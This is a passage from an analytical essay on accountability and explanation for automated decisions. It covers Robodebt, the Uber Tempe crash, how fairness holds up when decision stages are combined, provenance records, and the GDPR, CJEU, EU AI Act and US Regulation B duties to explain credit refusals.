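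In an invented example, a benefit of $500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. Her employer reports $13,000 for the whole year. The system averages this to $500 a fortnight, calculates that she was overpaid $200 in each of the 13 fortnights, and bills her for $2,600, although she owes nothing.

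Averaging could also favour the recipient. If she had drawn the full benefit all year without declaring her earnings, she would owe $5,850, but the system would bill her for only $5,200. The Ombudsman noted that errors went in both directions.

Robodebt had no statistical component. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who points out that it was not technically an AI system. In Lipton's terms the calculation was simulatable, since anyone with the employer's figure and a calculator could repeat it. The department expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, compared with about 20,000 a year under the old manual process. It made much of the saving by no longer asking employers for records and leaving recipients to find their own payslips, some several years old.

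The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent forum with access to the department's staff and documents, investigated after receiving many complaints. In April 2017, after examining the business rules, it was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had when it made each decision. Its report recommended clearer letters, more help for recipients and an evaluation before any expansion, but did not comment on the policy rationale. The woman's $2,600 debt would have passed this test of accuracy because the system calculated it correctly from the income it had wrongly attributed to her.

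The scheme continued until November 2019. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a $1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020. A royal commission later found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the income rules in the Social Security Act. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, quotes the commissioner's dismay that the Ombudsman, the privacy regulator and the appeals tribunal had failed to hinder the scheme. However clearly the department explained the arithmetic, a forum could find the legal fault only by comparing the calculation with the Act, and someone then had to respond to the result.

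Explanations mattered to the people who received the bills. Many who complained to the Ombudsman had not realised that the system would average their income, and staff couldn't always explain their debts clearly. Better letters might have prompted more people to send in payslips. One of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) is therefore that agencies describe automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear path to review, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. Other recommendations concern oversight and discipline. Agencies would have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations, the Ombudsman would keep a log of communications with them, and former agency heads could face disciplinary declarations.

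The duty to help addresses what happened during the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation. In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission reported on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that one had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four. It did not refer either person to prosecutors, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The government as a whole had already paid heavily. For the two individuals, the main consequence of the Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation was the published finding, which counts under Bovens's definition because consequences can be informal.

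### The Tempe crash: a sequence that investigators reconstructed

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's automated driving system, with a human operator in the driver's seat, struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The failure can be traced through the system using accounts of the investigation in Fortune (2019), Smart Cities Dive and Bus & Motorcoach News.

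| Stage | What it did |
|---|---|
| Detection | Picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact |
| Classification | Took her for a vehicle, changed its answer several times, and never correctly identified her as a pedestrian |
| Path prediction | Never predicted that she would cross in front of the car |
| Emergency response | Recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the response it was designed to make |
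| Human operator | Was looking down towards her phone |

This is a good example of what per-stage accounts can do. The sensors worked, but the system lost 4.4 seconds because it kept reclassifying the object. Uber made extensive changes to its software, and Fortune reports that the company told investigators the new version would, by its own estimate, have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. A fine or a payment to the family would not by itself have shown the engineers what to repair.

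The timeline also requires only a record of what each stage put out and when, which a computer can keep even if nobody can follow the computation inside the stage.

Explaining every stage doesn't settle who was responsible for the crash. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and also faulted Uber's safety procedures and Arizona's oversight of testing. Each of these judgements depends on a standard for what somebody should have done. The investigators found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The classifier's record shows the effect of that omission, but not who approved it, or whether it was reasonable to rely on the operator to make up for it. A more detailed account of the 5.6 seconds before impact, down to the individual weights, would not have helped divide the blame.

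Like an ombudsman, the NTSB can ask questions and reach a judgement but has to leave most consequences to others. It recommended new requirements for companies that test such systems. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that could impose them, replied in a letter in March 2020.

### When every stage is fair and the whole is not

In both cases, a forum could have found the fault by examining one stage closely enough, but sometimes no stage has a fault.

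Suppose the bank has two screens, one for income and one for time in the current job. Each passes 50 of the 100 applicants in group A and 50 of the 100 in group B. In group A, the same 50 people pass both screens and get loans. In group B, the 50 high earners have all changed jobs recently, so nobody passes both screens and nobody gets a loan. An auditor who compares selection rates stage by stage, as New York's rules require for hiring tools, will calculate a perfect ratio of 1 for each screen, even though the ratio for the whole process is 0.

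The disparity can arise even if both screens are one-line rules, because it depends on how income and length of service are related among the applicants, which neither rule describes. An auditor would miss the disparity even if no errors built up as she combined the explanations of the two stages.

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied such failures in general. They mainly use a standard called individual fairness, under which people who are similar for the purpose at hand must have similar chances. If D(u, v) is the difference between applicants u and v on a scale from 0 to 1, and p_u and p_v are their chances of approval, then a lender is fair when

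|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v)

Suppose the difference between two applicants is 0.1, and every lender gives one of them a 10% chance and the other 20%. Each lender meets the standard exactly. But borrowers usually care about getting at least one loan, and if both apply to two lenders that decide independently, their chances of that are 19% and 36%. The gap is now 17 points, so the market as a whole fails the standard even though every lender meets it. The gap would shrink again if they applied to enough lenders, because both would almost certainly get a loan somewhere. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any nontrivial similarity measure, some set of fair lenders will fail in this way.

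They also find that if the existing lenders are jointly fair and give everyone at least an even chance of a loan, adding another fair lender that also gives everyone at least an even chance can't make the market unfair.

Measures that compare whole groups can also give odd results. In one of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, everyone in group B has a 75% chance of success, while half of group A has a 100% chance and the other half 50%, so the groups have the same average. If everyone applies twice and needs one success, 93.75% of group B succeeds but only 87.5% of group A. If everyone has to succeed both times, as with two screens in a row, group A does better, by 62.5% to 56.25%. The people and their chances at each step are the same in both cases. When one success is enough, individuals' chances end up closer together than they were for a single application, so Dwork and Ilvento regard the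 gap between the groups in that case as more of a technicality than an injustice.

Components that are unfair on their own can also combine into a fair system. If one model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a second does the reverse, and the bank assigns each application to one of them at random, both groups have a 50% approval rate. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of individual components can't reliably show whether the system is fair or unfair. The auditor has to decide which outcome matters (passing a screen, getting this loan, or getting any loan) and then test the whole system.

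### Recording how a decision came about

An auditor tracing a bad outcome back through a pipeline needs to know what passed between the stages. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed that organisations record the chain of data, components and actions that leads to a decision, and the decision's effects. The record would cover choices made during design and events while the system runs.

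For the refused applicant, it might show which version of the payslip reader extracted $3,200 and from which image, when the bureau last updated the file behind her score of 640, who approved the 8% cut-off, and that the loan officer confirmed the refusal after 40 seconds. A regulator would learn a good deal about the quality of the human review from the last entry.

Suppose her credit file contains a defaulted car loan that belongs to someone else with the same name. An explanation of the credit score would correctly show that the default lowered it. A provenance record would show which lender had reported the loan, so she would know whom to ask for a correction. The bureau could also use the record to find every bank and insurer that had used the false entry, and each of them could review its decision.

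Singh and colleagues define accountability as working out who is responsible for an event and who owes an explanation of it. On this view, legal accountability often requires information about the organisations involved and what they did with the data, rather than a full explanation of how an algorithm works. But records tend to stop at the boundary between organisations, and the loan pipeline crosses such a boundary three times. The bank would have to write record-keeping into its contracts with all its suppliers, and a large credit bureau might refuse.

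As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a record is only evidence, and technology alone will not solve the problem of accountability. A complete record of Robodebt would have listed every averaged income and letter, but somebody would still have had to object. People who expect an inquiry may also avoid recording awkward discussions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended standards for documenting important decisions and discussions across the public service, which would make gaps in the records easier to notice.

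### Systems that act over many steps

The stages of the loan pipeline always run in the same order. In newer systems, language models plan a task, call other software and choose the next step based on the results. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, January 2026) argues that explanations of the components can't account for these systems' failures.

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent process applications. At step 1, the agent reads a fortnightly payslip as a monthly one. At step 3, it calculates that this income wouldn't cover the applicant's rent and infers that she has an undeclared second job. At step 5, it asks for her tax returns, and at step 8, having received none, it closes the file as incomplete. Each later step follows sensibly from the one before, and an explanation of step 8 would correctly cite the missing tax returns. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar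 sequence, in which an error of perception limits the system's reasoning two steps later, affects its choice of tool after four steps, and causes a visible failure after seven.

They add that explanations of different components have no common unit. An investigator might have a map of important pixels from one component, a list of important words from another and a log of actions from a third, but be unable to tell from these which component contributed most to the failure. If the system serves many customers at once, she may also have to sort through thousands of explanations to find the ones that concern the failed request.

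Shapley values can be calculated for a system's components, but they may not be informative. If a system succeeds only when all four of its components work, each receives a quarter of the credit, whichever of them tends to fail. Zhu and colleagues argue that Shapley values wouldn't help because the calculation requires measuring how the system performs without each component, and a planner that receives no input can't do anything. That objection is too strong as it stands, since Chaughule and colleagues calculated the values in their study of suspicious Bitcoin transactions by giving each missing component a neutral output.

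*Interpreting Agentic Systems* reports no experiment, and the Tempe investigation is some evidence against the strongest version of its argument. In Tempe, too, an early error became visible only at a later stage, and investigators traced it from the outputs of the stages. With a full log of the loan system, an auditor could correct the payslip at step 1, rerun the rest, and see whether the file still closed. She would have to repeat this several times, since a language model may take a different course on each run. The result would explain the sequence of steps rather than any one component, and Zhu and colleagues call for methods of this kind. They also warn that few systems in use keep such detailed logs. They want regulators to ask for evidence that the whole system works safely in varied conditions, instead of checking that each component passes an interpretability test.

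### What a forum can establish without interpretability

Several kinds of accountability don't require anyone to understand a model.

| Mechanism | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome testing | How often decisions are wrong, and whether groups fare differently | Why, and whether one particular refusal was right |
| Provenance records | Which data, versions and organisations led to a decision | Whether the model made sensible use of the data |
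| A named responsible officer | Who has to answer | Whether anyone will ask, and whether the answer is good |
| Liability rules | Who pays for harm | What to repair, and harms for which nobody claims |

Outcome testing is the only one of these that would have found the problem with the two screens, but its results depend on which outcomes the auditor counts. In Robodebt, about 20% of cases in which the department contacted a recipient ended without a debt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman took some reassurance from the similar rate under the old manual process, but that figure couldn't reveal mistaken debts among people who never replied. Checking a few hundred debts calculated from averaged income against payslips would have been a better test.

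The auditor also has to choose the right groups to compare. Dwork and Ilvento describe a job advertiser who finds that its advertisements reach too few women, because companies selling household goods outbid it for new mothers. It raises its bids for all women and reaches equal numbers of women and men, but still reaches hardly any mothers. An auditor who compared only men and women would find nothing wrong, and the advertiser may not be allowed to collect data on who has children.

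Naming a responsible officer deals directly with the problem of many hands. The APS AI Tracker's *National Anti-Corruption Commission* records that version 2.0 of Australia's policy on AI in government requires an accountable official and a register of AI uses. Zhu and colleagues warn, however, of a "moral crumple zone", in which people who oversee an automated system take the blame for its failures. The loan officer could easily end up in that position, because her name is on the refusal but she has no say over the default model. The operator in Tempe is a harder case, since watching the road was her job. The bank would do better to name someone with the authority to change the cut-off or switch the model off. Even then, that person may leave before a problem comes to light. The Royal Commission recommended changing the law to make clear that the public service commissioner could investigate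 former agency heads.

Liability can work without an explanation of the system. If the bank has to compensate people for wrongful refusals whatever the cause, it has a reason to find the faulty stage itself, and it has far better access than an outside auditor. But somebody has to bring a claim. Robodebt took an average of about $2,000 from each person, which is seldom enough to justify an individual lawsuit, and the settlement came from a class action. Someone who is refused a loan may not know the refusal was wrongful. Courts also need a standard for deciding whether it was, which again raises the question of why the loan was refused.

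Suppose a bank refuses credit to an applicant who has returned from ten years abroad with a good income and almost no credit history. Tests show that the bank's decisions are accurate overall and treat the relevant groups alike. The records show that every input is correct, the head of credit risk is answerable for the model, and the bank would have to pay for an unlawful refusal. None of this shows whether the bank refused her because of her debts or because her credit file is nearly empty. The bank can justify using the model in general, but it can't give her a reason for this refusal, so she can't argue that the reason is a bad one. Only an explanation of the decision would help, but it could be end-to-end and needn't cover every stage.

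Explanations can also reveal problems in situations that nobody has tested. Tests on roads where everyone used the crosswalks would not have shown how Uber's car handled people who crossed elsewhere. An engineer who knew that the design did not account for those people could have predicted the problem before the car was on the road. Before the bank begins lending to students, its auditors could look for similar gaps, starting with how the default model treats someone who has never borrowed.

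## What do courts and regulators require to be explained?

The applicant who came back from ten years abroad needs to know why she in particular was refused. Lenders in the European Union and the United States must legally give her a reason, but neither jurisdiction requires them to make every statistical component interpretable. The two differ in how detailed the reason must be and in whether the companies that supply scores must also explain them.

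### A refused phone contract in Austria

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, known in court papers as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) rated her as not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered D&B to provide this information. D&B went to court, arguing that compliance would reveal a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how D&B had arrived at her score.

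D&B disclosed nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that D&B had already done enough, so CK sued again. This time the court appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to disclose to her. The expert's list included the personal data behind the score (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which everybody receives the same value. D&B was also to supply the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. In Lipton's terms, the expert wanted CK to be able to simulate the model. The court had reason to want this check because the information D&B had sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

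The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must allow her to tell which of her data D&B used. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The full trace of an applicant through FICO's ten subscales might therefore satisfy an auditor but fail as an explanation to the applicant. The CJEU added that a calculation's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it.

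They suggested that a counterfactual might be enough, so the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result. On that view, the bank in the loan pipeline could tell its applicant that she would have got the loan with a monthly income of $3,700, without describing any component. But a true counterfactual can still hide the effect of an applicant's sex, as Martens and colleagues pointed out. The duty to let people see which data the company used offers some protection, because a company whose score depended on sex would have to disclose that.

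The words "actually applied" also mean that if D&B gave the phone operator a different assessment from the one it described to CK, it has to explain the difference.

A company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled out a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the year of scores on the expert's list. A regulator or judge may therefore be able to study a formula that the applicant never sees. But CK obtained the CJEU ruling more than five years after her first court victory, over a contract worth €120 a year, and few people would persist that long.

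### When a score is itself the decision

The phone operator turned CK away, so it may seem odd that the credit agency had to explain itself. The CJEU had dealt with this problem in an earlier case about SCHUFA, a credit bureau with data on about 68 million people in Germany, according to vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). (The vzbv is the federation of German consumer organisations.)

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit bureau SCHUFA. The bureau told her her score and outlined its methods, but it refused to reveal the factors and their weights, and said that its clients made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when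 the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would owe no explanation, and the bank generally couldn't give one because it didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score.

The ruling also limits when a bureau may produce such a score. The GDPR prohibits basing decisions with significant effects solely on automated processing, unless they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented.

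A longer pipeline could reopen the gap that the CJEU closed, because the more scores a lender combines, the less likely any one of them is to be decisive. The loan applicant's credit score of 640 is one of five inputs to the default model, and a higher income could have got her the loan with the same score. As vzbv noted in a position paper, no general rule sets how strongly a score must influence a decision for the ruling to apply. If a court found that the 640 was not decisive, the bureau would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the bank still couldn't.

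### A score that anyone can add up

SCHUFA has since introduced a much simpler score. In *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, Fiedler (2026) reported in March that the new score was replacing the basic score consumers used to see, and that people could now calculate their own. The score is the sum of points on twelve criteria and ranges from 100 to 999. The previous method used about 250 data points, according to the law firm PwC Legal. Someone with no payment disruptions, such as a default or a debt-collection case, gets 264 points on that criterion. Someone who has just settled one gets 100, which rises to 135 after a year and 152 after two. If a disruption is still unresolved, SCHUFA doesn't calculate a score.

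The bureau attributes the change to new borrowing habits since 2016 and to people's wish for control over their data, so it is unclear how much the CJEU's ruling contributed.

Complaints have continued, and vzbv examined cases that people brought to consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. One person with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts had a score of 695 and felt harmed by it. Others objected to losing points for moving house or for switching banks to avoid fees, and one asked what their flat had to do with their finances. Some had asked SCHUFA about their own score and received only general information. vzbv chose especially striking cases and warns that they can't show how common such problems are, but they show that people may want more than the arithmetic. Someone can add up twelve numbers correctly and still not know why a recent move should count against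 them. Asking why is a request for what Bovens calls justification.

The score a person adds up may also differ from the one her lender uses. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, around 25% of the bureau's industry-score customers had switched to the new score, and the bureau expected about 50% to have done so by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get its approval before switching. Germany has also passed a more detailed law on scoring, section 37a of its data protection act, which was due to take effect in November 2026.

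### Newer duties in the EU

Since 20 November 2026, EU countries have had to apply a new Consumer Credit Directive. Under Article 18(8), reproduced by Lawplayer, consumers can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, including the assessment's logic and risks. This right applies even if a loan officer reviews every refusal. A bank might try to use such reviews to avoid the GDPR's right to an explanation, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Arroyo Amayuelas (2025), in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits*, argues that the directive still needs the GDPR and the AI Act to complement it.

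The AI Act adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. One, in Article 13, requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a bank, to interpret the output and use it properly. This is the closest EU law comes to requiring interpretable components, but the duty is to the bank rather than the applicant, and interpreting an output is easier than following the computation behind it. The bank may only need to know what a 9% probability of default means and for which borrowers the estimate is unreliable.

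Article 86 gives the applicant the right to obtain from the bank a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this right also covers decisions in which a person takes part, provided they are based on the system's output.

Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act were both to apply from 2 August 2026. A July 2026 amendment, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for a list of uses, which National Law Review confirms includes credit assessment. The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) both still give 2 August 2026 as the date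 for provisions without their own date.

Article 86 has formally applied for four months. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the Act's rules defining those systems have been postponed, so an applicant may not be able to use the right until December 2027. Even then it may add little for loans, because Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, as the Consumer Credit Directive largely does.

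Older systems may be exempt from both duties. If a high-risk system was in use before the rules took effect, the Act will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which have to comply by August 2030. A private bank that introduced a default model in November 2027 and never changed its design might never have to give anyone an explanation under the Act. Banks and regulators may well disagree about whether retraining a model on new loans changes its design.

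The amendment also strengthened Article 25(4), which requires a company that supplies a component of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Regulators will be able to fine companies that fail to do so. This could give the bank in the loan pipeline more information about the components it buys, though the applicant would not receive it.

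### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals for far longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days to tell a refused applicant either the specific reasons or that she has the right to ask for them, as *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, from Consumer Compliance Outlook, explains. The lender must give the principal reasons. Under the rule, quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, a discussion among bankers, it is not enough to cite internal policies or a failure to reach a qualifying score on the lender's own system.

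Under the CFPB's official interpretation, a reason must accurately describe a factor that the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why that factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The applicant who returned from abroad would learn whether the bank refused her because of her debts or her short credit history. She would not learn how much longer her history needed to be, which the kind of counterfactual the CJEU suggested would tell her.

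Lenders also have some choice of method. For a scorecard, they may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The two can give different reasons, as in this invented case:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 25 | 40 |
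| Income | 15 | 28 | 26 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 12 | 15 |

She falls furthest short on income (13 points) when compared with people who just passed, but on payment history (20 points) when compared with all applicants. The lender may use either comparison, so it can choose the explanation that suits it. Bordt and colleagues raise this objection to post-hoc explanations, but it also applies to a scorecard that anyone can read.

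A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers the bureau's score. If a lender used a credit score in refusing an applicant, it has to tell her the score and usually up to four key factors that lowered it. According to the official interpretation, this list doesn't satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal itself. For example, a missed payment might have lowered her score the most, even though the lender refused her mainly because of her existing debts. The two laws therefore require one explanation of an upstream stage, the score, and another of the decision, but nobody has to show her how the two are related.

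The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they could not use a model so complicated that it prevented them from giving the accurate reasons the law requires for refusing credit. The agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* describes the withdrawal of several guidance documents on refusals based on AI or complex credit models.

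The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, which has no exception for complex models. A bank that can't identify its principal reasons still violates the regulation. But an applicant can no longer cite a current CFPB statement that says so directly, and would have to argue from the regulation's wording.

### What banking supervisors ask for

US banking supervisors are mainly concerned that a faulty model could lose a bank money. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with new guidance that creates no duty to applicants.

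The agencies mention interpretability when discussing how to check that a model's design makes sense. They suggest that examining a model's theory may be important in some cases, while interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical in others. A bank could therefore compare its model's default predictions with those of an established scorecard, check both against actual defaults, and approve the model without anyone following its computation.

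The agencies' advice on aggregate risk is more relevant to a pipeline. They consider it sound practice to assess models together as well as individually, looking for interactions, dependencies, and shared data or assumptions. Suppose the fraud vendor and the credit bureau both buy address records from the same company. A mistake in the applicant's address could worsen both her scores, and the default model would treat the two scores as independent signs of risk. A bank that validated each model separately could easily miss this. But the agencies don't set out a method for assessing models together, and an end-to-end explanation is only one way a bank might do it.

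Even if a vendor won't share its code, the agencies still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the vendor's model, including its design, development data and performance, and to keep comparing its output with actual outcomes. A bank with no access to the fraud model could still compare the model's scores with actual cases of fraud, but it would struggle to judge the design without the vendor's help.

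The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance, but a bank that followed it would still have some reason to check the payslip reader. The agencies count the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk, and the payslip reader supplies the default model's income figures.

However, a bank doesn't have to follow any of this. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices resulting from poor model management. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the threshold for the old guidance was $1 billion, and the new text puts less emphasis on the independence of the people who validate models. The agencies plan to ask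 for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI, so they may yet issue rules for components like the payslip reader.

### The loan pipeline, stage by stage

Suppose one bank runs the loan pipeline in the United States and another runs an identical one in Germany. The table shows what a refused applicant at each bank can expect to learn about each stage. It leaves out the AI Act's postponed duties.

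| Stage | In Germany | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Payslip reader | The income it recorded, if she asks, but not how it read the payslip | Perhaps that income was a reason |
| Fraud score | Its role, if it matters to the bank's assessment | The factor behind it, if that was a principal reason |
| Credit score | How the bureau calculated it, if the bank draws strongly on it | The score and the key factors that lowered it |
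| Default model | The logic of the assessment | The principal reasons for refusal |
| Cut-off rule | Probably that one exists, but not why it is 8% | Nothing |
| Human reviewer | A person's review of her case, if she asks | The reviewer's reasons, if they differ from the model's |

Neither country requires anyone to tell the applicant how the payslip reader works. The AI Act may not change this, because it exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task, and its recitals give the example of turning unstructured data into structured data.

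The fraud score is nearly as well protected. The Act's category for credit assessment excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The applicant's score of 12 was low, so it was not a reason for her refusal, and the American bank wouldn't have to mention it. If a score of 85 were the main reason for refusing another applicant, the bank would have to give a specific reason, which only the vendor might know. The duty falls on the bank, so it would have to get the reason from the vendor or stop relying on the score.

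The payslip reader could do more harm without anyone noticing. Suppose it records the applicant's income as $2,300 instead of $3,200. The American bank's letter could truthfully give "income" as the reason for refusing her, and Regulation B doesn't require the bank to state the figure it used. She might conclude that she earns too little and not apply again. In Germany, she could use her GDPR right to see the data the bank holds about her, and she would find the mistake by comparing the recorded income with her payslip.
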